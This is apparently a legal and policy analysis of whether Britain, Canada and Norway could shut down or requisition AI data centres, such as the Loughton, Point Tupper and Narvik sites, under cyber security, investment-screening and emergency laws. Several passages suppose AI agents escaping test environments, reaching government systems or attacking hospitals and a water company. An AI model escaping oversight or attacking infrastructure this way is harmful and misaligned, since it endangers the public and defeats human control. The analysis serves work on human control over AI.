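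The daily penalty is even weaker. The test-case cluster costs more than $11 million a day to provide, so a penalty of £100,000 a day would add about 1% to that cost. A parent company that badly wanted to finish a training run could afford to pay it. The minister must also send a notice and consider the company's reply before imposing a penalty. A large American firm would probably comply because it wants to keep doing business in Britain, and perhaps because it is unsure whether the presumption would protect it.

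Officials would have no right to operate the machines themselves, even if an operator ignored a direction. The government describes inspections by Ofcom, demands for information and penalties, but no step-in power.

A company could ask the courts to review both the direction and any penalty. Judges would probably defer to the minister's view of the risk, as the High Court did in the FTDI case. A company would have a better chance of disputing whether a compromise exists, because that question is more factual and the company knows its own systems.

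### A cluster that is working normally

The first condition is the main obstacle to using the bill as a general power over AI. A minister cannot issue a direction unless the cluster has an intruder or a fault, or one is in prospect. The policy paper refers to "imminent or live threats", and on that wording a general worry that a model is becoming too capable would not be enough.

Some cases are less clear, such as an AI agent that gets out of its test environment and into parts of the cluster it has no permission to use. Nobody has broken in from outside, and every chip is doing what its software instructs. Yet the agent has gained unauthorised access to a computer system, which looks like a security compromise in the ordinary sense of the words. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, mentions recent incidents in which AI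 agents broke out of test environments and reached government systems.

Or suppose the tenant's model stays on the servers it is meant to run on but sends attacks to a British water company. The compromised system would then be the water company's, and a minister could certainly give that company directions. The minister could direct the data centre only if the law allows an order to one regulated company because of a threat to another's systems. That would depend on how a court read the word "relevant" in the first condition. Ministers would want to settle the question before an emergency.

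A minister could not use this power to obtain computing capacity. The minister could order an operator to isolate some machines or preserve evidence, but not to reserve a third of the cluster for British researchers, because that has nothing to do with a security compromise.

### Attempts to add a shutdown power

Several politicians noticed that the bill would regulate data centres without giving anyone a clear right to stop the AI running in them. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a new clause for the bill's report stage in the House of Commons that would have let ministers create "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys, in an "AI security or operational emergency". ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, reproduces the text in *Alex Sobel's amendment*.

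Sobel's clause would have covered clusters that were working normally, because the emergency could lie in what the AI was doing even if the building's own systems were sound. But it would only have allowed ministers to write regulations later, so it would not have created a usable power by itself. Its wording also left room for dispute, because the tenant usually deploys the AI system, rather than the data centre. A court might have read the phrase generously, but an operator could have argued that the tenant's model was not the data centre's to switch off. That argument would not have applied to the building, which the clause covered separately.

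The clause did not get into the bill. MPs completed the report stage and the final Commons debate on 16 June 2026. They also voted 255 to 77 against a proposal for a national strategy on dependence on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

In August the government proposed extending the bill with new measures for essential services, including a possible ban on buying from suppliers it considers risky (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). British telecoms law already contains a similar power, which ministers used to order mobile networks to remove equipment made by China's Huawei from their 5G systems by the end of 2027. Such a ban could stop an AI cluster's operator from buying network switches or replacement parts, but it would be a slow way to stop a site that already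 had its chips. The obvious targets are suppliers from hostile states, so American chip makers are unlikely to be affected.

The argument about a shutdown power revived when the bill reached the House of Lords. A committee of peers examined it in detail on 1 and 3 September, according to the timetable in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Within days peers were calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, which the press called a "kill switch". In *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, Kelly (2026) reported an objection from the technology industry that British firms would still depend on foreign technology, so a switch would need to be combined with more domestic supply.

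Ministers rejected the idea for a different reason, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report. They said that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available elsewhere or somebody abroad developed another.

This argument works well for access to a model but poorly for activity at a particular site. If a company serves its model from thirty sites around the world, closing the British one inconveniences British users without reducing the danger. But the British site matters if thieves are copying the model's weights from a cluster there, or if an escaped AI agent is running only on British chips. Shutting the site would also interrupt a training run there, though the company could resume it abroad from the last saved copy if it had enough spare chips.

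Within weeks the government moved some way towards its critics. On 12 October the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told MPs in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that ministers were considering how the bill could better protect essential services against AI-driven cyber attacks and loss of control. Narayan's examples were reporting near misses and studying AI incidents so that others could learn from them. Narayan also said that officials were planning how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Officials can use such a plan to find out whom to contact, but it does not oblige that person to switch anything off.

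A week later, on 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment's stated purpose was to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and ministers promised to consult industry and set out the details in secondary legislation.

Critics thought the clause did far more than that. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) described a broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers run their own tests, and punish those that refuse. On Smith's reading, the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre uses its model. Smith also objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last stage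 at which Parliament could make substantial changes, leaving perhaps a single day, 26 October, to debate it.

The complaint about scrutiny is hard to answer, especially as ministers will write the detail later. Smith's economic objection is weaker. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the United Kingdom and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Those delays happened before the clause existed, so they cannot show what effect it would have. They do suggest that developers sometimes keep products out of countries whose rules they dislike.

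Even on Smith's account, the clause covers inspection and testing and does not let a minister halt a model. It may also not cover a developer that rents machines in an AI cluster, because that developer is the data centre's customer, not its supplier. A developer whose model helps to run the cooling system would count as a supplier. The MPs' committee still listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British law when it published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, a month after the amendment. The committee observed that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Clusters on British soil do not present that difficulty, which makes it odder that the bill has no express power to stop them.

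### The November vote

Peers defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of the legislation and for a register of foreign powers that threaten British cyber security (Martin, 2026, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Neither change concerned the shutdown of data centres. The AI clause was not among the defeats, so it presumably went into the bill. On 16 November a Lords committee on national resilience said the bill would set useful minimum standards but was limited in scope, and urged ministers to widen it.

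On 24 November, MPs voted by 260 to 98 to reject Lords Amendment 108, with Labour casting 258 of the votes for rejection and the Conservatives 85 of those against, according to Ayes and Noes, a website that records parliamentary votes (*Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Because the government's own MPs voted it down, the amendment was presumably one of the two on which peers had defeated ministers.

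The bill was therefore due back in the Lords on 7 December 2026. Both Houses must agree on the same text before it becomes law. The power of direction and the rules for data centres will start only when ministers bring them into force through secondary legislation, and the rules for calculating turnover must come first. Until then, a minister who wanted to stop a data centre within a day would have to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act or the operator's voluntary cooperation.

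### How the powers would apply at Loughton

A planned site at Loughton in Essex, just outside London, shows how these laws might work on a real project. In September 2025 Nscale, the British company behind the Narvik data centre, and Microsoft announced a cluster there with 50 megawatts of computing power, expandable to 90. It was to hold about 23,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for Microsoft's cloud service, due in early 2027 at the earliest. Loughton would be a tenth the size of the test-case cluster but well above both the bill's thresholds.

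At Loughton, Nscale would provide the building, and Microsoft would use the machines to serve its own customers. If intruders were copying a model there, a minister with the new power could direct both companies, Nscale as a data centre operator and Microsoft as a cloud provider. The direction to Microsoft would matter more at first, because its engineers could cut off the affected machines and leave the others running. Nscale could shut down the whole site by cutting the main and backup power, but it might not know which racks held the model.

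The AI developer whose model was at risk might be a third company that rents capacity from Microsoft. It would be the quickest to recognise the theft, but the minister might have no power to direct it. It would probably cooperate anyway, since it would want the theft stopped even more than the government did. It would be more worrying if the developer's own model were the danger and the developer disagreed. The minister could then direct Microsoft or Nscale instead, but only after finding that a relevant system had been compromised.

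Under current law, the minister would need emergency regulations instead. These regulations could name all three companies and require an immediate shutdown, and Nscale's British managers would have good reason to comply. Microsoft could still move the work to a data centre in another country within hours, if it had spare capacity there. A shutdown at Loughton would protect whatever was still on the machines there, but not copies already transferred elsewhere.

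Reserving capacity would be harder. A third of Loughton's capacity is about 17 megawatts, which costs about $140 million a year to provide at Epoch AI's rate. The cyber security bill gives ministers no power to claim it. Emergency regulations could give them that power during a pandemic or a large attack on British networks, but ministers would have to renew the regulations every month and would probably have to pay for the capacity. Given the sum involved, they would find it simpler to sign a contract with Nscale or Microsoft.

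## Canada's investment review and emergency law

A foreign company that plans to build a data centre in Canada may face a national security review before construction begins. Part IV.1 of the *Investment Canada Act* (1985) applies when a "non-Canadian" establishes a new business, as well as when one acquires an existing business. British screening applies only when somebody acquires a company or an asset.

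Part IV.1 of the Act also lets the government review purchases of any value, including a foreign investor's takeover of a Canadian business or its purchase of all or part of an entity that does some of its work in Canada. The entity needs only a place of operations, a worker, or an asset that it uses in Canada. Canada could therefore review a foreign purchase of an American cloud company that uses one rack of its own in Toronto, even if the parties signed the deal in Delaware.

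Canadian buyers are exempt from Canada's investment review, whereas the British law also covers domestic buyers. A company with a majority of Canadian owners normally counts as Canadian, but one owned half by a Canadian and half by a foreigner does not. In security cases, the minister of industry can also treat a company as foreign if foreigners control it in fact, regardless of who owns its shares. If the company withholds the information needed to decide this, the minister can declare it foreign.

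The rule on new businesses also has a gap. The Act defines a business as new if the investor does not already carry it on in Canada and it is unrelated to the investor's other Canadian businesses, with an exception for cultural industries. A cloud company that has run data centres in Quebec for ten years could argue that another one in Alberta is only an expansion. If it sets up a separate company for the new site, as developers often do, the government can review the establishment of that company. The investor most likely to escape review is an established one that builds within its existing Canadian company, on land it already has.

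### From the first notice to a cabinet order

A review begins on the day the minister first learns of an investment. The Government of Canada's *National Security Review of Investments Regulations* (2009) give the minister 45 days from a complete filing to warn the investor that a full review may follow, and another 45 to order one. The full review takes up to 45 days, and the minister can add 45 more. The cabinet then has 20 days to decide. The whole process takes at most 200 days unless the minister and the investor agree to a longer review. An investor who receives a notice before going ahead with the investment has to wait for the outcome.

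Few cases reach the later stages of this process. The government carried out 30 extended reviews in 2024–25, averaging 102 days each, according to a handout from the law firm BLG.

Foreign investors must notify the government when they take over or start a business, but they may do so up to 30 days afterwards. The government's first deadline, 45 days to issue a notice, runs from the filing, so it never expires if the investor doesn't file. Investors currently don't have to file for smaller stakes, but the government can review such a stake for up to five years after the purchase, unless the investor files voluntarily and the 45 days pass without a notice.

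At the end of a full review, the minister can clear the investment, either outright or because the investor has given binding written promises, called undertakings. The minister must refer the investment to the cabinet if satisfied that it would injure national security, or if the evidence does not settle whether it would.

The cabinet can take "any measures in respect of the investment" that it considers advisable to protect national security. The Act's examples are a ban, approval on conditions, and an order to give up control or sell the stake. This is a looser test than Britain's, where a minister must reasonably consider each part of an order necessary and proportionate. A Canadian cabinet could probably require a cluster's foreign owner to keep its security staff in Canada, admit government inspectors and refuse customers from certain countries. The measures must still concern the investment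 and protect national security, so the cabinet could not use the Act to regulate a site that had passed review years earlier.

An investor cannot appeal the decision but can ask the Federal Court to review it, with part of the case heard in private. The minister must report each cabinet order within 30 days to a committee of parliamentarians and an independent review agency, both of which oversee national security work.

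### The 2024 amendments

Parliament amended the Act in 2024 through Bill C-34, and many of the changes took effect on 3 September that year. The minister can now order a full review without asking the cabinet, as the law firm McMillan explains in *Canada expands interim measures and disclosure powers*. The minister can also accept undertakings in place of a cabinet order and impose interim conditions during a review. For an AI cluster, an interim condition might stop the new owner from moving chips or copying files abroad.

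The most important change for data centres is a new filing duty that is not yet in force. According to Blakes' *Foreign Investment in Canada* (2026), investors in sensitive sectors will have to file before they complete a deal, even for some minority investments that currently need no filing. BLG includes AI and digital infrastructure among these sectors, but the government will set the list in regulations. The law firm Cassels expected a consultation on the regulations in the fall of 2026 and a start date in early 2027. The duty was still not in force in mid-October, according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *New critical path for critical minerals deals* (2026).

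Failure to make one of these filings will cost at least C$500,000. For most other breaches, Parliament raised the maximum penalty to C$25,000 a day, but law firms differ on whether the increase has taken effect. Fasken (2026) lists it among the changes still to come, and McMillan among those already in effect. Neither sum would deter the owner of a large AI cluster. The government's better remedy is to ask a court to order compliance, because a company that disobeys the order is in contempt.

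### The order to wind up TikTok's Canadian business

Canada has used the Act against a foreign technology company already operating in the country. In November 2024 the government ordered the dissolution of TikTok Technology Canada, the local company of the Chinese-owned video app. The government had reviewed the establishment of the Canadian company as an investment, rather than an acquisition of TikTok.

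The government cited national security risks but did not specify them. BetaKit's *Court allows TikTok to continue operating in Canada, for now* noted that officials also did not make clear why the risks came from TikTok's Canadian business and not from the app, which had more than 14 million users in the country. The order required TikTok to close its offices but left the app available, so the company could have kept collecting Canadians' data from abroad, while Canada would have lost the local staff its regulators could question.

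TikTok challenged the order in the Federal Court and kept its offices open. On 21 January 2026 Justice Russel Zinn set the order aside and sent the case back to the minister, Mélanie Joly. The government had itself asked for this ruling as part of a settlement, as the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) pointed out, though early reports presented it as a government defeat. The judge did not examine the substance of the case, so it remains unclear whether such an order would survive a contested hearing, or how much the government would have to reveal about its reasons.

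The new review ended on 9 March 2026, sixteen months after the government had ordered TikTok to leave, and this time the government let the business stay. *Minister Joly’s statement on the outcome of the further national security review* (Government of Canada, 2026) lists the undertakings TikTok gave. The company will control access to Canadian users' data through new security gateways and improve its protection of children. An independent monitor will audit the data controls continuously, and TikTok will keep a physical presence in Canada.

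An American AI company would probably reach such an agreement faster than a Chinese-owned one, since it would start with more goodwill. The TikTok undertakings would also adapt easily to a cluster, with a monitor checking access to model weights instead of user data. A wind-up order would do more damage to a data centre than to an app, because the machines are in Canada. It would stop the local company's work there but would not give the government the chips, which the owner could sell or, if the order allowed, ship home.

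### Four kinds of emergency

Once an investment has passed review, the federal government's broadest powers over the site come from the Emergencies Act of 1988. It replaced the War Measures Act, which governments had used in both world wars and in 1970, when the cabinet suspended civil liberties after Quebec separatists kidnapped two people.

The Emergencies Act can be used only in a national emergency, which is an urgent, critical and temporary situation that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. The situation must either seriously endanger Canadians' lives, health or safety on a scale beyond a province's capacity or authority, or seriously threaten the government's ability to preserve the country's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity. The cabinet's powers over property depend on which of four types of emergency it declares.

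| Type of emergency | Cause | Main powers over a data centre | First period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | Natural disaster, disease, accident or pollution | Requisition and use of property; orders to provide essential services | 90 days |
| Public order | Threats to the security of Canada, such as espionage, sabotage or serious political violence | Bans on the use of specified property; control of public utilities and services; orders to provide essential services | 30 days |
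| International | Coercion or serious force involving Canada and another country | Control of a specified industry, including its equipment; appropriation and use of property or services | 60 days |
| War | Real or imminent armed conflict involving Canada or an ally | Almost any order the cabinet reasonably believes necessary or advisable, except conscription | 120 days |

The categories cover some AI incidents better than others. A foreign state's theft of a model is espionage, which counts as a threat to the security of Canada if it is directed against the country or harms its interests. Canadian law therefore fits such a theft better than the British emergency statute does. But the theft would also have to be serious enough to amount to a national emergency, and a court might question whether it was an emergency for Canada if the model belonged to a Californian company.

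An AI agent that escaped and attacked hospitals would easily be serious enough to declare an emergency, but the cabinet might struggle to classify it. The public order category covers espionage, sabotage and political violence, and an agent following a badly written instruction fits none of these. The government might have a stronger case if it called the escape an accident and declared a public welfare emergency. The cabinet could then requisition the cluster and have government technicians switch it off. No court has ruled on either argument.

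The cabinet can act on the day it declares an emergency, and anyone who disobeys its orders risks up to five years in prison. Ministers must put a motion to confirm the declaration before both Houses within seven sitting days, and the emergency ends if either House votes the motion down. A parliamentary committee then reviews how the government uses its powers, and an inquiry must follow after the emergency ends.

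The responsible minister must also award reasonable compensation to anyone who suffers loss, injury or damage because of something done under the Act, and the Act does not limit this to Canadians. The British statute contains no such duty. A foreign owner may also have a claim under an investment treaty.

### The litigation over the 2022 convoy

No government used the Emergencies Act in its first 34 years. On 14 February 2022 Justin Trudeau's cabinet declared a public order emergency over the Freedom Convoy, a protest against Covid rules in which trucks blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The emergency regulations banned certain protests and required banks to freeze accounts without a court order, according to the Canadian Constitution Foundation, one of the groups that later sued. The government ended the emergency after nine days.

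The inquiry that followed, led by Justice Paul Rouleau, concluded with some reluctance that the cabinet had met the threshold. The courts disagreed. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court held that the declaration was unreasonable, because economic damage from the blockades did not amount to serious violence and police had been able to deal with most of the protests under ordinary law.

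The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld that result in January 2026. JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that Parliament had drafted the Emergencies Act in "narrowly defined terms" to prevent a repeat of abuses under the War Measures Act. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a legal commentary, courts in the common law world had usually deferred to governments on emergency declarations. The ruling therefore departs from the English High Court's deference in the FTDI case.

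The government appealed, and on 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the case (Bronskill, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*, 2026). The government accuses the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" (The Canadian Press, *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*, 2026). The Supreme Court had not ruled by early December, so the lower courts' stricter reading stands for now.

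On that reading, a cabinet that shut down an AI cluster would need evidence of a threat that fits the statutory definition, and a reason why the police, the regulators and the company could not deal with it. Financial loss to an AI company would not be enough. The government's objection to being judged in hindsight has some merit, because ministers may have only an hour's worth of confused logs when they decide. The first judgment on the convoy came almost two years after the event, so a court is unlikely to stop a shutdown that takes one afternoon. The prospect of losing later might still make ministers hesitate when they have little time.

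### Bill C-8 leaves data centres out

Canada passed a cyber security law, Bill C-8, in June 2026, while the British bill was still before Parliament. The first of Bill C-8's two main parts amends the Telecommunications Act to let the government compel action against threats to the telecoms system, and it took effect at once. The second creates the Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act. Most of that act's obligations will start only when the cabinet sets a date, as the law firm Osler explains in *Canada's Bill C-8* (2026). In a June news release, the Government of Canada (2026) promised to phase the act in.

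Under the new cyber Act, the cabinet could direct a designated operator to take "any measure" to protect a critical cyber system, if it reasonably believed the direction necessary. The cabinet would have to weigh the effects on safety, privacy, the operator's finances and its service to customers. It could not direct anyone to intercept private communications or decode encrypted ones. The operator would have to keep the direction secret, and the minister would have 90 days to tell the two oversight bodies about it.

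Data centres are not in the schedule to the Government of Canada's *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (2026), which lists telecommunications, cross-border and interprovincial pipelines and power lines, nuclear energy, federally regulated transport, banking, and clearing and settlement. The cabinet can add a service that is vital to national security or public safety, but only if the businesses providing it are under federal authority. The provinces regulate most property and local business, probably including ordinary data centres. Parliament might have to claim jurisdiction over large AI clusters in a new law, as it did for nuclear energy in the 1940s.

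The cyber Act could still affect a cluster indirectly. If a bank ran its payment systems on rented machines there, the cabinet could direct the bank to move them or to demand better security from its supplier. A telecoms company might also receive directions about a data centre it owned if the site supported its network. Under the telecoms amendments, an order to the company that runs the fibre could isolate a site without affecting its power supply. But the stated purpose of those powers is to protect the telecoms system, and stealing a copy of a model over an ordinary connection does not harm that system.

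### The powers applied to Point Tupper

In October 2026 the American AI company Anthropic signed a lease for a data centre at Point Tupper on Cape Breton Island, Nova Scotia. It is the company's first data centre agreement in Canada, according to Reuters' *Anthropic signs lease for first Canadian data center* (2026). The developer, EverWind, plans to open 95 megawatts in late 2027 and may expand to 420 megawatts in 2028, which would bring the site close to the size of the test-case cluster. The lease runs for 20 years, according to McIntyre's *Anthropic revealed as client for EverWind’s $10B Nova Scotia data centre* (2026).

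Anthropic usually buys computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, but here it will rent space and electricity directly from the site's owner, so it will presumably run the machines itself or hire someone to do so. The government would deal with EverWind about the building and the electricity, and with Anthropic about everything on the chips.

Canada's powers are strongest over a sale. The government could review any foreign purchase of the company that owns the site, even of a small stake. Once Anthropic had machines or staff in Nova Scotia, the government could also review the purchase of a stake in Anthropic by an investor from outside Canada and the United States. If Anthropic passed its lease to another foreign company, the transfer alone might not count as an investment, but the new tenant would probably be establishing a business in Canada, which the government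 could review. A foreign tenant that already ran data centres in Canada could call the lease an expansion and might avoid review, and a Canadian tenant would avoid it.

The government might also be able to review the present arrangement. Anthropic has been hiring Canadian staff to find sites and secure electricity, aiming to bring "gigawatts of compute online" in the country. Running its own cluster looks like a new business, unless Anthropic's earlier activities in Canada count as a related one. The government's power to review EverWind's part depends on whether Canadians control the company. The government could most easily obtain undertakings about security or access for inspectors through a review now, before the site opens, since the lease may not provide another opportunity for 20 years.

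A shutdown within a day would be much harder to order. If intruders were copying a Claude model at Point Tupper, no security review would normally be open, so the minister could not impose interim conditions. The cabinet would have to declare a public order emergency and ban the use of the site. If the effects of an emergency are confined to one province, the cabinet cannot declare it unless the provincial government has indicated that the situation exceeds its capacity or authority. But the effects of a stolen model would almost certainly spread beyond Nova Scotia, and in an urgent case affecting several provinces, the cabinet could wait to consult them until after the declaration.

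As at Loughton, the companies would probably help to stop a theft, and phoning them would be faster than declaring an emergency. The legal power matters more if the government thinks a model is dangerous and Anthropic does not. The cabinet would then need to prove a national emergency, and after the convoy rulings, a forecast of what the model might do would be weak grounds for declaring one.

Nova Scotia has its own emergency law and regulates local electricity, so it may be able to put pressure on the site sooner than Ottawa can. The project is already controversial. Claudia Chender, leader of the province's New Democratic Party, asked how the provincial government would enforce Anthropic's promises to pay for grid upgrades and fund community priorities. Global News' *‘Just not acceptable’* (2026) reported that both opposition parties called for an emergency sitting of the legislature.

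Providing a third of the first phase, about 32 megawatts, would cost some $270 million a year at Epoch AI's rate. In a pandemic, the cabinet could declare a public welfare emergency, requisition that share for vaccine research and order the people who run the machines to keep them going. It would have to pay reasonable compensation and renew the declaration every 90 days. In a confrontation with a foreign state, it could declare an international emergency and control the use of the equipment for 60 days at a time. Neither power would help Canadian scientists who simply wanted more computing power.

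A different part of the Investment Canada Act may be more useful for securing computing capacity for Canadian universities. When a foreign company takes control of a large Canadian business, the minister must decide whether the deal is likely to be of "net benefit" to Canada, and buyers often give undertakings on jobs, research or investment to win approval. The threshold for a private American buyer is roughly C$2 billion, and EverWind expects private investment of more than C$8 billion in the campus. The minister could therefore ask a buyer of the finished campus to set aside capacity for Canadian universities, without having to show a threat to national security. This applies only to takeovers, so an American company that builds its own cluster would not have to offer anything.

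## Norway's Security Act and requisition laws

Section 2-5 of Norway's Security Act of 2018 lets the cabinet order any company in the country to stop an activity that may threaten national security. The cabinet does not have to wait for a sale of the company, as it would under British screening law, or declare an emergency first, as it would in Canada. The section would probably let the government switch off the AI data centre near Narvik within a day. It is much less useful for obtaining computing power from the site, which would require older laws written for wars and supply crises.

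### From Stargate Norway to a Microsoft site

Stargate is OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. In July 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate Norway with Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker. Nscale (2025) set a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* lists 230 megawatts of planned capacity, with a possible 290 more later. Nscale would build the site, Nscale and Aker expected to own half each, and OpenAI would be one of the first customers.

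OpenAI never concluded an agreement to rent the machines. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported in April that Microsoft would rent a further 30,000 chips there, on top of an earlier commitment of $6.2 billion. The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Secures Former OpenAI "Stargate" Site in Norway for AI Infrastructure* reports that the earlier deal runs for five years, which makes it worth about $1.2 billion a year. The known tenant is Microsoft, although Fenstad still named OpenAI as the customer in September. OpenAI might yet use some of the chips through Microsoft's cloud service, in which case the government would be dealing with a developer that had no contract with the site's owner.

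Sources differ on who owns the site. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* names Nscale as the owner, whereas The Energy Mag describes a joint venture with Aker. Fenstad calls Nscale itself Aker-owned, and Viseth (2026), in *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet*, describes it as dominated by Kjell Inge Røkke, Aker's main shareholder. These accounts would be consistent if Aker had exchanged its half of the site for shares in Nscale. On any of them, the owner is either a British company with a powerful Norwegian investor or a partnership between the two. Nordscale Operations, a joint venture between Nscale and Nordkraft, is to manage the facilities.

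The campus is still supposed to reach 230 megawatts, a little under half the size of the test-case cluster and about 1% of Norway's record electricity consumption. The 100 megawatts now under contract are not due until 2027, so the target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 looks out of reach. Elsewhere in Norway, Nscale has asked the national grid company for one gigawatt at a site in Helgeland, further south, and 140 megawatts at another site.

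### Bringing a company under the Act

The Security Act applies automatically to public bodies and to suppliers in classified procurements. It applies to any other company only if a ministry decides that it should. The *Act relating to national security (Security Act)* (Lovdata, 2018, the justice ministry's English translation) requires a ministry to make that decision for companies that handle classified information, or that control infrastructure or carry out activities of vital importance to "fundamental national functions". These functions are services and production that the state needs to protect national security.

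In 2023, parliament widened the test to let a ministry designate a company that is vital to national security even if it supports no particular national function. If a company is significant to national security but not vital, the ministry can apply only the Act's ownership rules to it. Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 116* (2023), the text parliament adopted, requires the ministry to warn the company beforehand.

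No ministry appears to have announced such a decision about Narvik. As long as the machines mainly serve Microsoft's customers elsewhere in Europe, a ministry might struggle to call the site vital to Norway. It would have a better case if the health service or the armed forces came to depend on the cluster. The test of significant importance would be easier to meet and would still give the government a say over the site's ownership.

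Under full designation, the government would also learn more about what happens inside the data centre. A designated company must assess its risks and take proportionate security measures. It must notify the Norwegian National Security Authority immediately if threatening activity affects it or if it reasonably suspects such activity. The equivalent deadline in the British cyber security bill is 24 hours. The authority can inspect the site and order improvements if their cost is reasonable. The cabinet can block a purchase of equipment for a critical system, or set conditions on it, if the purchase carries a security risk. At Narvik, that could apply to network switches or even the chips.

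### When an investor buys a stake

Norwegian and foreign buyers must both notify the ministry if they want to acquire at least a third of a designated company, or significant influence over its management by other means. The rule also covers indirect purchases, so if a ministry had designated Nscale's Norwegian subsidiary, an investor buying a third of the British parent would have to notify that ministry.

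The ministry then has 60 working days, about three months, to approve the purchase or refer it to the cabinet. If it asks for more information within the first 50 days, the 60-day period pauses until the buyer replies. If the purchase may create a "not insignificant risk" to national security interests, the cabinet can forbid it or attach conditions. The Act sets no deadline for the cabinet's decision.

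Parliament decided in 2023 to lower the first threshold to 10% and to require new notices when a buyer reaches 20%, a third, half, two-thirds and 90%. Buyers would have to wait for the government's answer before completing a deal, and sellers and target companies would also have to give notice of some purchases. More than three years later, the cabinet has not brought these changes into force. Sætermo (2026), in *Doing Business In... 2026*, confirmed in July that they had not taken effect, and the government appears to have announced no starting date since. Until they do, a buyer can complete a purchase the day after notifying the ministry.

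The ownership rules would not cover a deal in which Microsoft transferred its place at Narvik to another company, because no shares would change hands. They also do not cover any deal if no ministry has designated the site. In both cases the government can use section 2-5 instead. According to a guide by the National Security Authority (NSM), that section applies to every company, including those not otherwise subject to the Act, and to activities that have not yet begun.

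Section 2-5 also allows the cabinet to reopen a deal it has already cleared. Norwegian administrative law normally restricts when an authority can reverse its own decisions, but the section sets that restriction aside. The section also applies even if another law or permit allows the activity. In Britain, ministers generally cannot reopen a purchase after clearing it. If relations with the home state of Nscale's new owner worsened five years after a sale, the Norwegian cabinet could still restrict what that owner did at Narvik, provided it could identify a risk.

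### The sale of Bergen Engines

In February 2021 the British engineering company Rolls-Royce agreed to sell Bergen Engines, whose factory on the Norwegian coast makes engines for ships and power plants, for about €150 million. The buyer was TMH International, a Swiss-registered subsidiary of the Russian group Transmashholding. The Norwegian authorities had not objected when Rolls-Royce told them about its plans some weeks earlier, but politicians and defence experts objected after the announcement. In early March the government had the companies pause the sale while it investigated, and the cabinet prohibited it before the end of the month.

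*Defence investments and ownership control* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wikborg Rein, summarises the cabinet's reasons for using section 2-5. Transmashholding had ties to the Russian elite and defence industry, and sensitive technology might have reached the Russian authorities. Bergen Engines also supplied the Norwegian defence sector and owned land next to defence installations. *Foreign Powers Can Still Buy Strategic Property in Norway* (Teige, 2026) notes that this land lies near the northern sea approach to Bergen.

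The government prohibited the sale less than two months after it was announced, which was faster than an average British review. It could do so only because the sale had become public and had not yet closed. An official who had understood the first warning could have started the process in the winter. NSM's guide now stresses early notice and coordination between ministries.

Rolls-Royce later sold the company to Langley Holdings, a British group, for about €63 million. Section 2-5 does not provide for compensation, and an owner that has to find another buyer may lose a lot of money, as LetterOne did in Britain.

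Some of the cabinet's reasons could apply to Narvik, since the technology is sensitive and the army has a camp nearby at Bjerkvik. But the most important reason, the buyer's connection with the Russian state, would not apply if an American company bought the data centre. The cabinet could probably stop a Russian or Chinese purchase on much the same grounds. To stop an American one, it would need evidence of a specific danger, such as a plan to end a service that the Norwegian armed forces relied on. Even then, it would be more natural to allow the purchase on condition that the service continued than to prohibit it.

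### Switching off a working cluster

Section 2-5 of the Security Act covers intentional acts that may harm national security interests, and any other planned or ongoing activity that may create a "not insignificant risk" of a threat to them. The Act defines those interests broadly, to include defence, relations with other states, economic stability, and the basic security of the population.

Intruders who copied a model at Narvik would be committing an intentional act. The cabinet could argue that the theft endangered Norway's defence, or its relations with the United States if the model were American. Unlike British ministers acting under the Civil Contingencies Act, it would not have to show a threat to lives or essential supplies.

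The second part of the test matters more for accidents. If an AI agent running at Narvik began to attack hospitals without anyone intending it, the cabinet could treat the agent's operation as an ongoing activity that created a risk. It might be able to treat a training run that officials considered dangerous the same way, even if every machine was working as its owner wished. The British bill would not cover such a cluster unless a system was compromised, and Canada's cabinet would have to prove a national emergency. Norway's cabinet would have to show that the risk was real and that a shutdown was necessary to prevent it, which would be difficult if the only evidence was a forecast of what a future model might do.

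The decision belongs to the King in Council, which is the cabinet meeting formally with the monarch. The council usually meets on Fridays, but the government can call an extra meeting at short notice. Ministers should first obtain opinions from bodies with relevant expertise, but the section sets no waiting period. A same-day order therefore seems legally possible if ministers can agree on what is happening.

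The cabinet could address its order to Nscale, Nordscale Operations, Microsoft and the model's developer together. This is an advantage over the British bill, which may give ministers no power over a developer that only rents machines. Anyone who intentionally or negligently disobeys the order risks a fine or up to a year in prison. Parliament adopted this penalty in 2023, and it took effect in June 2024.

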